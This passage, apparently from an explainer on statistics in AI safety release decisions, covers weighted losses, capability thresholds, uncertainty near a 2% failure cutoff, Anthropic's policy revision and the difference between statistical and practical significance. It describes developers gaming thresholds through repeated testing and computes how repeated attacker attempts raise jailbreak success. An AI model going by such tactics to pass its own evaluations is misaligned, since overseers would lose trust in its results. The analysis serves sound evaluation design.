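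Most releases improve some results and worsen others. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) proposes giving each measure a weight and comparing the expected loss from launching a change with the expected loss from rolling it back. Suppose a new model's failure rate falls by 1 percentage point on profanity and rises by 0.1 points on weapons. If a weapons failure counts 20 times as much as a profanity failure, the loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1. People will disagree about the weight of 20, but if it is published, they can at least see where they disagree.

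### Thresholds in release decisions

Many developers have safety policies with thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these thresholds are usually based on what a model can do, as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm instead.

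Scores near any threshold are hard to interpret. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate is below 2%, and the model fails on 15 of 1,000 questions. Its measured rate of 1.5% passes, but with a uniform prior, there is still about a 16% probability that the true rate is above 2%. Reporting only a pass or fail leaves out this uncertainty.

Developers can also game a threshold by testing a model repeatedly. If passing requires a failure rate below 2% on a 1,000-question test, a model with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass about 13% of the time. With ten attempts on fresh questions, it would pass at least once about 75% of the time.

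The consequences of crossing a threshold can distort the assessment of whether it has been crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, partly because the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

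Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rigid commitments make it harder to do the wrong thing if the company has predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it hasn't. When staff consider a requirement unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

The case for fixed thresholds is that developers have strong reasons to find a result acceptable once they have seen it. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They argue that breaking a public commitment would have attracted scrutiny, but a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release won't have the same effect. They later became more positive, partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a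 company won't keep.

A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer can't easily change it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that lets its developer raise its own threshold if evidence emerges that more capable models are safe. The board would have to approve the change, with input from outside advisers. This is a reasonable way to correct a threshold that was too strict, but it leaves the final decision with the company.

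Developers can keep most of the benefits of a fixed threshold and still account for uncertainty. They could commit in advance to releasing a model only if the *upper end* of the 95% interval for its failure rate is below 2%. The model with 15 failures in 1,000 would not qualify, because its Wilson interval reaches 2.5%. It would need 11 failures or fewer. As with a non-inferiority test, using too few questions would make release harder. The developer could also specify beforehand how it will handle unclear results, such as by running one larger test on new questions or adding stronger safeguards. Anthropic chose stronger safeguards when it couldn't determine the biological risk.

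This rule is compatible with the ASA's third principle. It still requires good questions and accurate grading, and the 2% has to be based on a judgment about harm.

### Clear gains and useful gains

A gain can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a model's rate of safe answers rises from 98.0% to 98.2% on 100,000 independent questions, the p-value is about 0.001. The improvement would prevent 2,000 unsafe answers per million similar requests, which may matter little if those answers contain only mild insults. The one-point gain on 1,000 questions would prevent five times as many unsafe answers, but it isn't statistically significant.

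The 2019 editorial advises researchers to state what size of effect would matter before they collect data, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why the observed effect matters. A developer could do this by deciding how many fewer unsafe answers would outweigh the drawbacks of a new safety method, including any extra refusals of harmless requests.

How much a gain matters also depends on how many requests each person sends. If each user sends one, cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% halves the number who receive an unsafe answer. The same cut protects less against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once at a failure rate of 2%, and a 63% chance at 1%. With 500 attempts, success is almost certain at 2% and still 99.3% likely at 1%.
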